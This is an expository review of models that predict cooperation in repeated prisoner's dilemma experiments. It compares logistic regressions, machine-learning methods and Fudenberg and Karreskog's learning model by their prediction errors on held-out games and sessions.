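No model can predict every session exactly, because groups that play the same game under the same rules diverge by chance. In Fudenberg and Karreskog's data, the variance of average cooperation between sessions of the same treatment was 0.0145 in the first halves of sessions and 0.0196 in the second halves (standard deviations of 12 and 14 percentage points). A model that forecast the true average of every treatment would still miss individual sessions by about that much. Part of the spread comes from differences in supergame length, so a model that uses the actual lengths can do slightly better.

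The researchers also simulated sessions of 16 players with their own learning model and then fitted the same model to the results. Although this model had generated the data, its MSE on held-out sessions was 0.0101, a typical error of ten percentage points. The best machine-learning method had a typical error of 12 points on real sessions, only about two points more than the correct model had on simulated ones.

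Chance matters less for averages over several sessions. If sessions vary independently with a variance of 0.0145, the average of three has a variance of 0.0048, or a standard deviation of seven percentage points. Nay and Vorobeychik report prediction errors for whole games and Fudenberg and Karreskog report them for single sessions, so their figures are not directly comparable.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, turned the idea of a ceiling into a score:

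completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − irreducible error)

The irreducible error is what remains after the best possible use of the chosen predictors. It is estimated as the error of a lookup table that predicts the average response to each combination of predictors in the fitting data. In one example, people gave 8,906 valuations of 50 lotteries by stating the sure payment they considered as good as each lottery. The baseline, which predicts each lottery's expected value, had a mean squared error of 103.81, and the lookup table had 65.58. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat gains and losses differently, had 67.38. It achieved 36.43 of the lookup table's 38.23 reduction in error, so its completeness is 95%. Expected utility theory had an error of 99.67, so its completeness is 11%.

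The completeness score shows that, although an MSE of 67.38 looks large, almost none of it could be removed without new predictors, such as information about the individual. However, the score applies only to a particular data set and set of predictors. It also doesn't measure how well a model predicts new lotteries if, as here, the same 50 lotteries appear in both the fitting and the test data.

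Fudenberg and Karreskog did not have enough data to estimate the irreducible error for cooperation, so they reported improvement over a constant instead. The straight line in ΔRD improves on the constant by 63%. If the irreducible error were 0.0101, as in their simulations, the line would be about 79% complete. This rough estimate assumes that chance plays the same role in real sessions as in simulated ones.

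A model can also score high because it is flexible. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a companion measure, restrictiveness, which tests how well a model can fit artificial data. A model that fits almost any data set rules out little. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) extends completeness to the whole range of predictions a theory allows, so a theory scores lower if many of its possible parameter values fit badly. This matters for a new game because nobody can pick the best-fitting values after the game is played.

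### Transfer from one setting to another

Machine-learning methods now predict better than classic economic models in several areas, including bargaining and choices under risk, as Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, notes. Whether the advantage survives a change of setting is a separate question. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, studied it by fitting models in one "domain" and testing them in another. They define three measures:

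- Transfer error is the model's error in the new domain.
- Normalized transfer error divides this by the lowest error that any of the compared methods achieves when fitted to the new domain itself.
- Transfer deterioration divides it by the error of the same model when refitted to the new domain, and so shows how much new data would help.

The data are valuations of lotteries by 44 groups of participants from 14 papers. Within a single group, two machine-learning methods, random forests and kernel regression, each predicted better than expected utility and prospect theory in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's error was only 1.06 times that of the random forest.

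The order of prospect theory and the random forest changed when Andrews and colleagues fitted each method to one group and tested it on another. The middle 90% of normalized transfer errors ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The two methods transferred equally well in their best cases, but the random forest's largest errors were much larger. The gap narrowed when they fitted the methods to three groups instead of one. One paper supplied 30 of the 44 groups, but the gap remained when they treated all the groups from each paper as a single group.

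The random forest did badly mainly when the lotteries changed, rather than when the people did. In the paper with 30 groups, one from each of 30 countries, nearly all the participants valued the same 27 lotteries, and the methods' transfer errors were almost indistinguishable. This suggests that flexible methods' poor transfer is not explained by their learning the quirks of one group of people.

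Andrews and colleagues give an example in which the models are fitted to a single observation, that people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A decision tree then predicts $3 for every lottery. Expected utility theory uses the observation to estimate how much people dislike risk, and predicts about $10.80 for a lottery that pays $20 with probability 0.1 and $10 otherwise. If people value that lottery at $11, the theory's prediction is about $0.20 too low and the tree's is $8 too low.

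Running a familiar prisoner's dilemma in a new laboratory changes only the people, whereas changing the payoffs makes a new game. How well a model can predict a new game depends on how well the games used to fit it cover the range of possible games. Dal Bó and Fréchette's six treatments from 2011 vary only R and δ, so r2 equals r1 plus 0.34 in every one of them. No method fitted to these six games alone could learn the separate effects of the two ratios from the data. It would need either other games or a theory of how each ratio affects cooperation.

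Andrews and colleagues can also put a guarantee on their forecasts of error, provided that new domains come from the same distribution as the old ones. If a researcher has n domains and fits the model to r of them at a time, the error in a new domain stays below the τ-quantile of the observed transfer errors with probability at least

τ(n − r)/(n + 1)

With 44 groups, one used for fitting and τ = 0.95, the guaranteed probability is 91%. With 30 games and 29 used for fitting, as in Nay and Vorobeychik's test, it is 3%. The true probability may be far higher, but 30 games are too few for such a guarantee when fitting the model takes nearly all of them.

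## One two-part logistic model for thirty games

Nay and Vorobeychik combined most of the elements described so far in a single model, with one logistic equation for round 1 and another for later rounds. They assembled 168,386 choices from 30 games and tested the model on each game after fitting it to the other 29. Given only the rules of a new game, the model predicts average cooperation with a typical error of 13 percentage points, compared with 20 for a constant prediction. But a simpler model did slightly better at this, and one of their main conclusions about which rules matter most conflicts with experiments in the same data.

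### The games

The data come from eight papers. Three were discussed above: Dal Bó (2005), Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), and the study of reversed choices by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber. The other five are Andreoni and Miller (1993), Bereby-Meyer and Roth (2006), Duffy and Ochs (2009), Kunreuther and colleagues (2009), and Friedman and Oprea (2012). Nay and Vorobeychik left out one-shot games and games against computers. Supergames lasted about five rounds on average, and the longest lasted 38.

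| Paper | Games | End of supergame | δ | r1 | r2 | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dal Bó | 8 | four fixed, four random | 0.5, 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.61, 0.72 | 12–36% |
| Dal Bó and Fréchette | 6 | random | 0.5, 0.75 | 0.18–0.61 | 0.53–0.95 | 10–76% |
| Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber | 6 | random | 0.875 | 0.20–0.60 | 0.60–0.80 | 34–78% |
| Friedman and Oprea | 4 | fixed | 0.875 | 0.11–0.43 | 0.56–0.71 | 27–62% |
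| Bereby-Meyer and Roth | 2 | fixed | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 35%, 60% |
| Kunreuther and colleagues | 2 | fixed | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 31%, 57% |
| Andreoni and Miller | 1 | fixed | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 43% |
| Duffy and Ochs | 1 | random | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 56% |

A game of fixed length has no continuation probability, so Nay and Vorobeychik gave it the δ of a randomly ending game with the same expected length. For a ten-round game, δ is 0.9.

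Four more variables describe the rules:

- Infinite is 1 if the supergame ends at random and 0 if its length is fixed.
- Risk is 1 if the payoffs are partly random, as in one of Bereby-Meyer and Roth's games and one of Kunreuther and colleagues'. For these games, r1 and r2 use the expected payoffs.
- Error is the probability that a computer reverses a player's choice. It is above zero only in five of the games from Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber.
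- Continuous is 1 for Friedman and Oprea's four games and 0 for all others.

The name of the last variable is misleading. Friedman and Oprea studied play in continuous time, but the data include only their treatment that divided each game into eight subperiods, which they considered comparable to ordinary repeated games of ten rounds. In practice, the variable indicates which paper a game came from.

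### The two equations

For round 1, the model is

log-odds = a₀ + a₁r1 + a₂r2 + a₃Risk + a₄Error + a₅δ + a₆(r1 × δ) + a₇(r2 × δ) + a₈Infinite + a₉Continuous

The equation for later rounds has the same terms, with their own coefficients b₀ to b₉, and adds five more:

… + b₁₀(δ × Infinite) + b₁₁Own + b₁₂Other + b₁₃(Error × Other) + b₁₄t

Own and Other are the two players' actions in the previous round, and t is the number of the current round. The first equation has 10 coefficients. The second has 15, and 11 of these are on terms that depend only on the game.

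Because r1 and δ both appear in the first equation, a model based on ΔRD is a special case of it. The products of δ with r1 and r2 let the effect of the continuation probability vary with the payoffs. The log-odds change with δ at a rate of a₅ + a₆r1 + a₇r2, so a₅ alone is the effect in a game where r1 and r2 are both zero. No prisoner's dilemma has such payoffs, so reading a₅ as "the effect of δ" would be a mistake.

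The product of δ and Infinite appears only in the second equation. Before round 1, δ describes the expected length of both kinds of game. As play continues, the expected number of remaining rounds stays the same in games that end at random but falls each round in games of fixed length. The product allows for some of this difference. But the round number t has the same coefficient in both kinds of game, so the equation cannot make cooperation fall faster as a known last round approaches, as it did in Dal Bó's four-round games.

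The product of Error and Other lets the model represent players reacting less to a partner's action when a computer may have reversed it. The equation has no product of Own and Other, so it probably predicts too little cooperation after CC and too much after a one-sided defection. It also leaves out how many supergames a participant has already played, although the gap in cooperation rates between favourable and unfavourable games grows with experience.

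Nay and Vorobeychik estimated both equations with ordinary logistic regression, which has no terms for differences between people. Anyone who wants to add them needs to know which choices belong to the same person. A copy of the data in a package for the statistics program R, documented as *NV_games*, contains up to nine earlier rounds of both players' actions and payoffs but no column for the player, the session or the number of the supergame. (The documentation also describes delta as the probability that the game ends. In the original article it is the probability that the game continues.)

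### Predicting the next choice

Nay and Vorobeychik compared the model with four alternatives in the next-action tests, where predictions use the real history of the held-out game. The static-only model uses the first equation in every round. The dynamic-only model uses the second equation in every round, with coin tosses in place of the missing history in round 1. The third alternative uses the average cooperation rate in the fitting data, and the fourth is a learning model called functional experience-weighted attraction (fEWA).

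| | Full | Static only | Dynamic only | fEWA | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, round 1 | 68% | 62% | 57% | 48% | 48% |
| Accuracy, later rounds | 86% | 68% | 85% | 62% | 62% |
| Loss per choice, round 1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Loss per choice, later rounds | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Each loss is the negative of the average log-likelihood per game, divided by the average number of choices per game. A forecast of 50% for every choice would have a loss of 0.69. In round 1, the full model's loss of 0.60 means that it gave the actual choices an average probability (geometric mean) of 55%, only slightly better than 50%. In later rounds the average is 70%. Knowing what happened in the previous round therefore helps much more in predicting a person's next choice than knowing the rules of the game helps in predicting their first.

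Nay and Vorobeychik call 86% accuracy "a remarkably good prediction", but they did not compare it with the rule that people repeat their last action. That rule would also be right about 86% of the time after round 1 at the pooled rates from Fudenberg and Karreskog's 161 sessions. The two data sets differ, so the match is partly a coincidence, but it suggests that most of the accuracy comes from people's tendency to repeat their last action.

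Nay and Gilligan (2016), in *Data-Driven Dynamic Decision Models*, provide a benchmark from data closer to Nay and Vorobeychik's. They used 135,388 choices from five of the eight papers to search for the simple automaton that best predicted them. An automaton is a rule with a few internal states, each of which means either cooperate or defect. Their search algorithm started with random rules, kept the more accurate ones, and repeatedly recombined and altered them. The best two-state rule starts by cooperating, then cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round. It was right 82% of the time on a held-out fifth of the choices. Tit-for-tat was right 77% of the time, Grim 72%, and 16 other strategies between 46% and 77%.

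The winning rule doesn't use the payoffs or δ. If its 82% accuracy includes first rounds, as its fixed opening move suggests, it should be compared with the logistic model's accuracy over all rounds, which is about 83% when 68% and 86% are weighted by the numbers of choices. The logistic model's test was harder, because it involved predicting whole games that the model had not been fitted to, but information about the game seems to add little to this kind of accuracy.

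More flexible methods have scored higher on easier tests. In *Predicting Cooperation and Designing Institutions*, an early version of the project, Nay (2014) used a combination of neural networks that scored 90% on held-out choices. The networks used more than 60 predictors, including what a player would do next under strategies such as tit-for-tat. A short summary does not mention holding out whole games, so the 90% may only show how well the networks predict other choices in games they were trained on.

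*Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks* (Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi, 2022) compares Nay and Vorobeychik's logistic model with a small recurrent neural network, which carries a memory of earlier rounds forward. It uses 8,257 sequences of nine choices from the same data, split at random into a fitting set and a test set. The mean squared error was 0.12 for the network and 0.75 for the logistic model. The logistic model's error is hard to believe, because forecasting 50% for every choice gives an error of 0.25, and a model that predicts only 0 or 1 and is right 86% of the time has an error of 0.14. It probably reflects how Lin and colleagues coded or scored the model. A network may well predict these sequences better, but this comparison can't show by how much, and the random split does not test either model on new games.

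### Why the same equation gives different results

In round 1, the full and static-only models use the same equation, so they should make the same predictions, but their accuracies are 68% and 62%. Similarly, the full and dynamic-only models share an equation in later rounds but have losses of 0.36 and 0.38.

The likely reason is that the models were fitted to different rounds. Nay and Vorobeychik say one advantage of the full model is that its first equation is trained only on first rounds and its second only on later ones. If they fitted each single-equation model to all rounds, that would explain both discrepancies. The static-only equation would describe average cooperation over a whole supergame, which is often lower than in round 1. The dynamic-only equation would have been fitted partly to first rounds with an invented history, which would weaken its estimates of how people respond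 to a real one.

The full model and the dynamic-only model use the same predictors in later rounds, so on this reading the full model's advantage there comes from fitting the rounds separately. That advantage is statistically significant for both accuracy (p = 0.03) and likelihood (p < 0.001). In round 1, the full model's advantage over the static-only model is not significant for either accuracy (p = 0.07) or likelihood (p = 0.31).

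### Predicting a whole game from its rules

In the whole-path tests, the model received only the rules of the held-out game. Nay and Vorobeychik scored its simulated average for each of the 30 games and its averages for single rounds, using up to eight rounds per game. Errors are RMSEs in percentage points.

| | Full | Static only | Dynamic only | fEWA | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game averages: error | 12.6 | 11.3 | 13.6 | 19.4 | 20.3 |
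| Game averages: correlation | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.11 | −0.72 |
| Single rounds: error | 14.9 | 15.4 | 16.3 | 21.3 | 22.4 |
| Single rounds: correlation | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.24 | −0.70 |

(The negative correlations of the constant are mainly the leave-one-out artefact.)

The static-only model predicted the game averages best. Its squared error was 69% lower than the constant's, and the full model's was 61% lower. The difference between the two models is not significant with only 30 games, but the result is plausible. If the static-only model was fitted to all rounds, it estimates average cooperation directly. The full model computes the average from simulated rounds, so an error in the first round carries over into later ones.

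For someone who needs only the average, the ten-coefficient equation is therefore at least as good a choice, and it requires no simulation. The second equation could help predict how cooperation changes from round to round, but even here the gain is small. The static-only model doesn't use the history of play or the round number, so it predicts the same cooperation rate in every round of a game. Its predictions still had a correlation of 0.71 with the actual rates in single rounds, compared with 0.76 for the full model, and their typical error was only half a percentage point larger. Most of the full model's correlation must therefore come from predicting differences between games rather than changes within them. The full model's advantage on single rounds is not significant either, even though the test treats the 212 rounds as independent.

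Results for individual games show the same pattern. Nay and Vorobeychik highlight a game where the model predicted the level of cooperation in the first round almost exactly, and its predictions for the next seven rounds correlated perfectly with actual cooperation. In their preprint, however, the correlations over time for two of Dal Bó's randomly ending games are −0.94 and −0.73, so the model got the direction of change wrong. These failures may not mean much, because both games have δ = 0.5. Only one supergame in 64 is expected to reach round 7, so the actual averages in late rounds come from few people.

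Nay and Vorobeychik also fitted the model to fewer than 29 games at a time by holding out larger groups. The full model still predicted better than the constant and fEWA until they split the games into only two groups, which left 15 games for fitting.

### Why the learning model did badly

Learning models of the fEWA kind give each action a score, called its attraction, and update it after every round. In the version by Ho, Camerer and Chong (2007), the new attraction of action j is

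A_j(t) = [φN × A_j(t − 1) + w_j × π_j(t)] / (φN + 1)

Here π_j(t) is what the action earned, or would have earned, against the partner's actual choice. N measures how much experience the player has, and φ determines how fast it fades. The weight w_j is 1 for the action the player chose and between 0 and 1 for the other one. The model calculates φ and the weights from the course of play. With two actions, the probability of cooperating is again a logistic curve:

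p = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(A_C − A_D)))

In any single round, defection earns more than cooperation whatever the partner does, so giving more weight to missed earnings makes the model predict more defection. The formula doesn't account for the risk that defecting now may lose the partner's cooperation later, which is the main reason to cooperate in a repeated game. Nay and Gilligan note that models in which people learn about single actions often predict poorly in games of cooperation or coordination, and they prefer models in which people follow strategies.

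Nay and Vorobeychik offer a different explanation for the poor result, which is that fEWA can account for the payoffs but not the other rules, such as δ or reversed choices, and so is unlikely to predict round 1 well. Both explanations probably contribute. In the simulations, fEWA's typical error for game averages was less than one percentage point below the constant's, so beating fEWA is weak evidence for the logistic model. It also does not count against models in which people learn from one supergame to the next, such as Fudenberg and Karreskog's.

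### What the importance scores measure

Nay and Vorobeychik ranked the terms of the second equation by the absolute value of their t-statistics, each of which is the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error. The player's own last action came first, and the product of δ and Infinite came last.

The top result agrees with all the other evidence on consistency, although much of that consistency may reflect stable differences between people. The scores of terms that describe the game are harder to interpret, because ordinary standard errors treat the 135,772 later choices as independent, but the coefficients of these terms depend on differences between 30 games. The product terms also make the scores harder to interpret, because they spread the importance of δ over several terms.

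Nay and Vorobeychik infer from the low score of the last term that expected length has the same effect whether or not the length is fixed. Dal Bó's matched games give this some direct support. Raising δ from 0.5 to 0.75 increased average cooperation by 12 points in both fixed-length comparisons, and by 12 and 5 points in the two with random termination.

They also examined "inertia", the chance that someone who cooperated in the last round does so again. Across the 30 games, the model's predictions of inertia correlated with actual inertia at 0.74, and δ was the strongest predictor of actual inertia, with a correlation of 0.71. Inertia depends on what partners do as well as on the rules. At the pooled rates from the 161 sessions, people who cooperated would do so again 90% of the time if nine in ten of their partners had also cooperated, but only 64% of the time if half had. Games with more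 cooperation therefore have more inertia even if everybody responds to the last round in the same way.

### The sensitivity analysis

To find out which rules matter most, Nay and Vorobeychik refitted the model to all 30 games and used it to simulate thousands of invented games. They drew δ between 0.45 and 0.95, Error between 0 and 0.5, and r1 and r2 between 0 and 1 with r1 below r2. Risk and Infinite were each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Continuous was always 0. They then calculated partial rank correlations, which measure how consistently cooperation rises or falls with one variable after adjusting for the others. δ and r2 had very large positive effects, Infinite and r1 had moderately large ones, and Error and Risk had negative effects.

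Many of the simulated games are unlike any in the data. Some are not repeated prisoner's dilemmas by Nay and Vorobeychik's definition, which requires 2R > T + S and hence an r2 above 0.5. If they drew r1 and r2 independently and discarded the draws with r1 above r2, a quarter of the simulated games fail this condition. The games in the data have r2 between 0.53 and 0.95, r1 between 0.11 and 0.61, δ between 0.5 and 0.9, and Error no higher than 0.125. Only about one in 12 simulated games falls within all four ranges.

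The range for Error is especially wide. At 0.5, the computer reverses half of all choices on average, so each final action is equally likely to be cooperation or defection, whatever the player intends. The data contain only three error rates, and cooperation does not fall steadily across them. In otherwise identical games, it was 74% without errors, 78% at 1/16 and 57% at 1/8. A straight line in log-odds fitted to these three points is an unreliable way to predict cooperation at an error rate of 0.4.

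The reported confidence intervals come from resampling the simulated games, so they do not reflect these problems and would narrow if the researchers ran more simulations. The uncertainty in the coefficients, which were estimated from 30 real games, matters more.

In further simulations, Nay and Vorobeychik fixed the level of cooperation in round 1. When nobody cooperated in that round but the rules were those the sensitivity analysis had found most favourable to cooperation, 43% of later choices were cooperative. When everybody cooperated in round 1 under the least favourable rules, 35% of later choices were. The results suggest that favourable rules can make up for a lack of cooperation at the start, though people forced into such a start might respond differently from those who chose it.

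### Does r2 matter more than r1?

Nay and Vorobeychik found it surprising that r2 had a larger effect than r1, the traditional index of cooperation. They concluded that rule-makers should care more about the gap between mutual cooperation and being the only cooperator (R − S) than about the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection (R − P).

Their own data allow a more direct check, because two of the papers changed one ratio while holding the other constant.

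| Games | Held constant | Changed | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dal Bó, two fixed rounds | r1 = 0.33 | r2 from 0.61 to 0.72 | 12% to 13% |
| Dal Bó, four fixed rounds | r1 = 0.33 | r2 from 0.61 to 0.72 | 24% to 25% |
| Dal Bó, random end, δ = 0.5 | r1 = 0.33 | r2 from 0.61 to 0.72 | 23% to 31% |
| Dal Bó, random end, δ = 0.75 | r1 = 0.33 | r2 from 0.61 to 0.72 | 35% to 36% |
| Friedman and Oprea | r2 = 0.56 | r1 from 0.11 to 0.33 | 27% to 54% |
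| Friedman and Oprea | r2 = 0.71 | r1 from 0.14 to 0.43 | 33% to 62% |

A rise of 0.1 in r2 increased cooperation by two to three percentage points on average, while the same rise in r1 increased it by 10 to 12. Dal Bó's games had less cooperation to begin with, which can make effects in percentage points look smaller, but the effect of r1 is still three to four times as large in log-odds. Comparing the two papers is imperfect because their games differ in length and Dal Bó used only one value of r1. Still, each effect comes from changing one ratio within one experiment, and together they suggest that r1 is the more important ratio.

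The regression could easily have got this wrong. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's six games and in those of Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, r1 and r2 rise together, so it is hard to separate their effects using these games alone. Part of the estimated effect of r2 must come from comparisons between papers, whose experiments also differed in participants, instructions and the amount of experience. The unrealistic payoffs in the simulations may have distorted the ranking further.

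A second problem with the practical advice is that lowering S also widens the gap between R and S. With Dal Bó's payoffs of T = 100, R = 75, P = 45 and S = 10, lowering S to −20 raises r2 from 0.72 to 0.79 and reduces r1 from 0.33 to 0.25. If r2 mattered much more than r1, lowering the payoff from being exploited could therefore increase cooperation. Yet the same change raises the loss l from 1.17 to 2.17 and the risk-dominance threshold for δ from 0.67 to 0.75, and both increases usually go with less cooperation.

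### Differences between papers

Holding out a whole paper at a time would be a harder test than holding out single games, and for some papers the model could not be fully estimated. If Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's games were held out, the remaining data would contain no information about the effect of reversed choices. Holding out Friedman and Oprea's games would make it impossible to estimate the coefficient of Continuous, so a researcher would have to guess how far to adjust predictions for those games.

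Two of the papers show how much experiments can differ. Andreoni and Miller's game and the version of Bereby-Meyer and Roth's without random payoffs both last ten rounds and have almost the same r2. Andreoni and Miller's game has the more favourable r1, at 0.25 against 0.18, but cooperation was 43% there and 60% in the other game. No variable in the model would lead it to predict 17 points more cooperation in Bereby-Meyer and Roth's game. Participants' experience or the instructions may explain the gap, but a forecaster could not see such a difference in the payoffs.

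The evidence on random payoffs is also thin. The model reproduced the direction of most of the original experiments' findings, but the one clear exception involved random payoffs. In Kunreuther and colleagues' experiment, which presented payoffs as losses, cooperation was 31% with random payoffs and 57% without them, but the model predicted only a small difference. When the game with random payoffs was held out, the model's estimate of the effect of Risk came from only one other game, which presented payoffs as gains.

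The original experiments varied one rule at a time, so the directions of several effects are well supported even without the model. Random payoffs lowered cooperation by about 25 points in both papers that tested them. In Dal Bó's matched games, random termination raised average cooperation by 11 to 18 points over a fixed length with the same expected number of rounds. The model adds predictions of the level of cooperation, and for games that resemble those in the data, these are much more accurate than predicting the same level for every game. An error of 11 to 13 points is small enough to distinguish a game in which most people cooperate from one in which few do, but too large to determine whether a proposed set of rules would lead to 50% or 60%.

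## Learning across repeated games and prediction for unseen treatments

The payoffs and δ affect people's choices more in the later supergames of a session than in the first. A regression that pools all supergames therefore estimates an average effect, which may be wrong for a session with more or fewer supergames. Fudenberg and Karreskog deal with this by modelling how people learn from one supergame to the next. In their tests, their model predicted behaviour in new games better than several machine-learning methods did, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

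### Experience changes the coefficients

Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted the same probit regression to first-round choices in supergames 1, 7 and 15. The table gives the marginal effects, which are changes in the probability of cooperating per unit of each predictor.

| Predictor | Supergame 1 | Supergame 7 | Supergame 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| l | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.14 |
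| δ | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Raising δ from 0.5 to 0.75 is thus associated with about 4 more percentage points of cooperation in the first supergame, 12 in the seventh and 22 in the fifteenth. Every treatment lasted at least seven supergames, so a change in the mix of games cannot explain the rise from 0.17 to 0.48. The 0.87 estimate is less certain because it comes from 1,030 people instead of 2,415 and from fewer than half the treatments.

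Inexperience may explain why early studies found little effect of δ. In Roth and Murnighan's 1978 experiment, people played only one supergame per treatment, against a programmed opponent. Dal Bó and Fréchette used their regressions to estimate how people would play the same game (g = l = 0.5) with different amounts of experience.

| First-round cooperation | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
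| Roth and Murnighan, actual | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| Estimate, supergame 1 | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Estimate, supergame 7 | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Estimate, supergame 15 | 20% | 50% | 81% |

The levels in the first two rows differ widely, perhaps because of the programmed opponent or because only the best player won a prize. But the effect of δ is similar, at 17 percentage points in the original experiment and 13 in the estimate for supergame 1. By supergame 15, the effect is 61 points.

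A logistic regression can allow for experience by including the number of the supergame, s, and its product with ΔRD:

log-odds = a₀ + a₁ΔRD + a₂s + a₃(ΔRD × s)

With a positive a₃, the effect of ΔRD grows by the same amount in every supergame, without limit. The equation also gives the same forecast for two sessions of the same treatment, even if one happened to have much longer supergames. But people are more likely to cooperate after a long supergame, or after meeting a partner who opened with cooperation. Mengel and colleagues also found that unusually long supergames early in a session raise cooperation for the rest of it. To represent such effects, a model has to track what happened to each player.

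### The six-parameter learning model

Fudenberg and Karreskog's equation for first rounds is a logistic regression on ΔRD with one extra term, e, for the player's experience:

log-odds of cooperating in round 1 of supergame s = α + βΔRD + e(s)

Everybody starts with e(1) = 0. After each supergame, experience changes according to

e(s) = e(s − 1) + λ × a(s − 1) × V(s − 1)

Here a is 1 if the player cooperated in the first round of the previous supergame and −1 if the player defected. V is the player's total payoff from that supergame, scaled so that mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection gives 0. A positive total makes the player more likely to repeat the opening move, and a negative total makes it less likely. λ sets the strength of learning.

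From round 2 onwards, players follow a semi-grim rule with three fixed probabilities of cooperation. These are the same for all people, games and supergames, so the game can affect later rounds only through what happens in round 1. The estimates, averaged over the fitting sets, are:

| α | β | λ | After CC | After CD or DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.268 | 1.291 | 0.182 | 99.5% | 35.5% | 1.2% |

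The model's cooperation rates after CC and DD are closer to 100% and 0%, respectively, than the pooled rates in the data. Fudenberg and Karreskog chose the values that best reproduce average cooperation over time, and these need not match individual choices. If some pairs sustain mutual cooperation much more reliably than others, a model that applies one rule to everybody may need a rate close to 100% after CC to make cooperation last as long as it does in the data.

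For example, take g = l = 2 and δ = 0.8. The risk-dominance threshold is 4/5, so ΔRD = 0 and the log-odds of cooperating in the first supergame are α, which gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.268), or 43.3%. Suppose the first supergame lasts the expected five rounds. The next table gives the probability of opening the second supergame with cooperation. The first two results are Fudenberg and Karreskog's, and the others follow from the rounded estimates.

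| First supergame | V | Change in log-odds | Cooperation in next round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate throughout | 5 | +0.91 | 65.6% |
| Player exploits partner in round 1, then both defect | 3 | −0.55 | 30.6% |
| Partner exploits player in round 1, then both defect | −2 | −0.36 | 34.7% |
| Both defect throughout | 0 | 0 | 43.3% |

The length of a supergame matters because a cooperative pair earns 1 in every round, while a player who exploits somebody earns 3 once and then nothing. The probability of opening the next supergame with cooperation would be 82% after ten rounds of mutual cooperation, but 48% after a single round.

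The example also helps explain why ΔRD is a good predictor. Suppose half of the partners open with cooperation, and nobody returns to cooperation after a one-sided defection. Over five rounds, players who open with cooperation then earn 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 on average, and players who open with defection earn 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Risk dominance is defined by this comparison. In a game with a higher ΔRD, opening with cooperation would earn more than opening with defection, and people would gradually learn to cooperate.

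Data from real sessions show much the same pattern. When ΔRD was negative, opening with defection earned more than opening with cooperation in all but one session. When ΔRD was between 0 and 0.15, neither opening consistently earned more. Accordingly, first-round cooperation fell over the session when ΔRD was negative, stayed near 50% when it was between 0 and 0.15, and rose when it was higher.

The direct effect of ΔRD in the model is small. Increasing it from 0 to 0.3 raises cooperation in the first supergame only from 43.3% to 53%. By the last supergame of a session, experience accounts for about 88% of the variation between treatments in the model's predicted first-round cooperation. The rules still matter, because payoffs and δ largely determine which experiences people have.

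This learner is sensitive to where the payoff scale has its zero, unlike a player who cares only about expected earnings. If mutual defection paid 1 instead of 0, people who defected throughout would become more likely to defect again. Fudenberg and Karreskog tested a version that estimates the zero point from the data, but its predictions were no better.

### Fitting the model by simulation

No formula gives the model's predicted cooperation rates, so Fudenberg and Karreskog fit the model by simulation. For each set of parameter values, they simulate a large population that plays the same number of supergames as a real session, with the same lengths. They then look for the values that minimize the average squared difference between simulated and actual cooperation across all rounds.

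A tiny change in a parameter often changes no simulated choice, so the error stays the same and can't be used to decide which way to adjust the parameter. Fudenberg and Karreskog therefore begin with 30 runs of an evolutionary algorithm, each of which repeatedly recombines 100 candidate sets of parameter values. They refine the best set from each run with a local search, then compare the 30 results using 3,000 simulated players and keep the best one.

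The simulation predicts a held-out session from that session's payoffs, δ and actual supergame lengths, without using any of its participants' choices. A forecaster who did not know the lengths would have to average over many random draws of them.

### Three tests on average cooperation

The 161 sessions come from 17 papers and include 2,612 participants. All supergames end at random, and players see each other's choices without error. Nearly all treatments have δ of at least 0.5, and cooperation is risk dominant in 113 of the sessions.

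Fudenberg and Karreskog compared their model with a constant, a linear regression on ΔRD and three machine-learning methods: lasso, support vector regression and boosted trees. Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty that shrinks coefficients and sets many of them to zero. Support vector regression fits a flexible curve and ignores errors below a chosen size. All three methods could use g, l, δ, ΔRD, the number of rounds and supergames, and the difference between actual and expected supergame lengths.

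In the first test, the researchers held out sessions, and in the second, they held out each of the five groups of treatments in turn. In the third, they fitted each method to the first halves of some sessions and predicted the second halves of others. The table gives the mean squared error of predicted average cooperation.

| Method | New sessions | Held-out groups | Second halves |
|---|---|---|---|
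| Constant | 0.0517 | 0.0885 | 0.0695 |
| Linear regression on ΔRD | 0.0189 | 0.0255 | 0.0281 |
| Lasso | 0.0143 | 0.0267 | 0.0284 |
| Support vector regression | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 0.0282 |
| Boosted trees | 0.0147 | 0.0454 | 0.0254 |
| Learning model | 0.0138 | 0.0177 | 0.0220 |

The learning model had the lowest error in all three tests, with typical errors of about 12, 13 and 15 percentage points. For new sessions, it clearly beat the linear regression, but its lead over the machine-learning methods is not significant. None of the methods has much room to improve here. If real sessions have the same irreducible error as the simulated ones (0.0101), the learning model achieves about 91% of the possible improvement over the constant.

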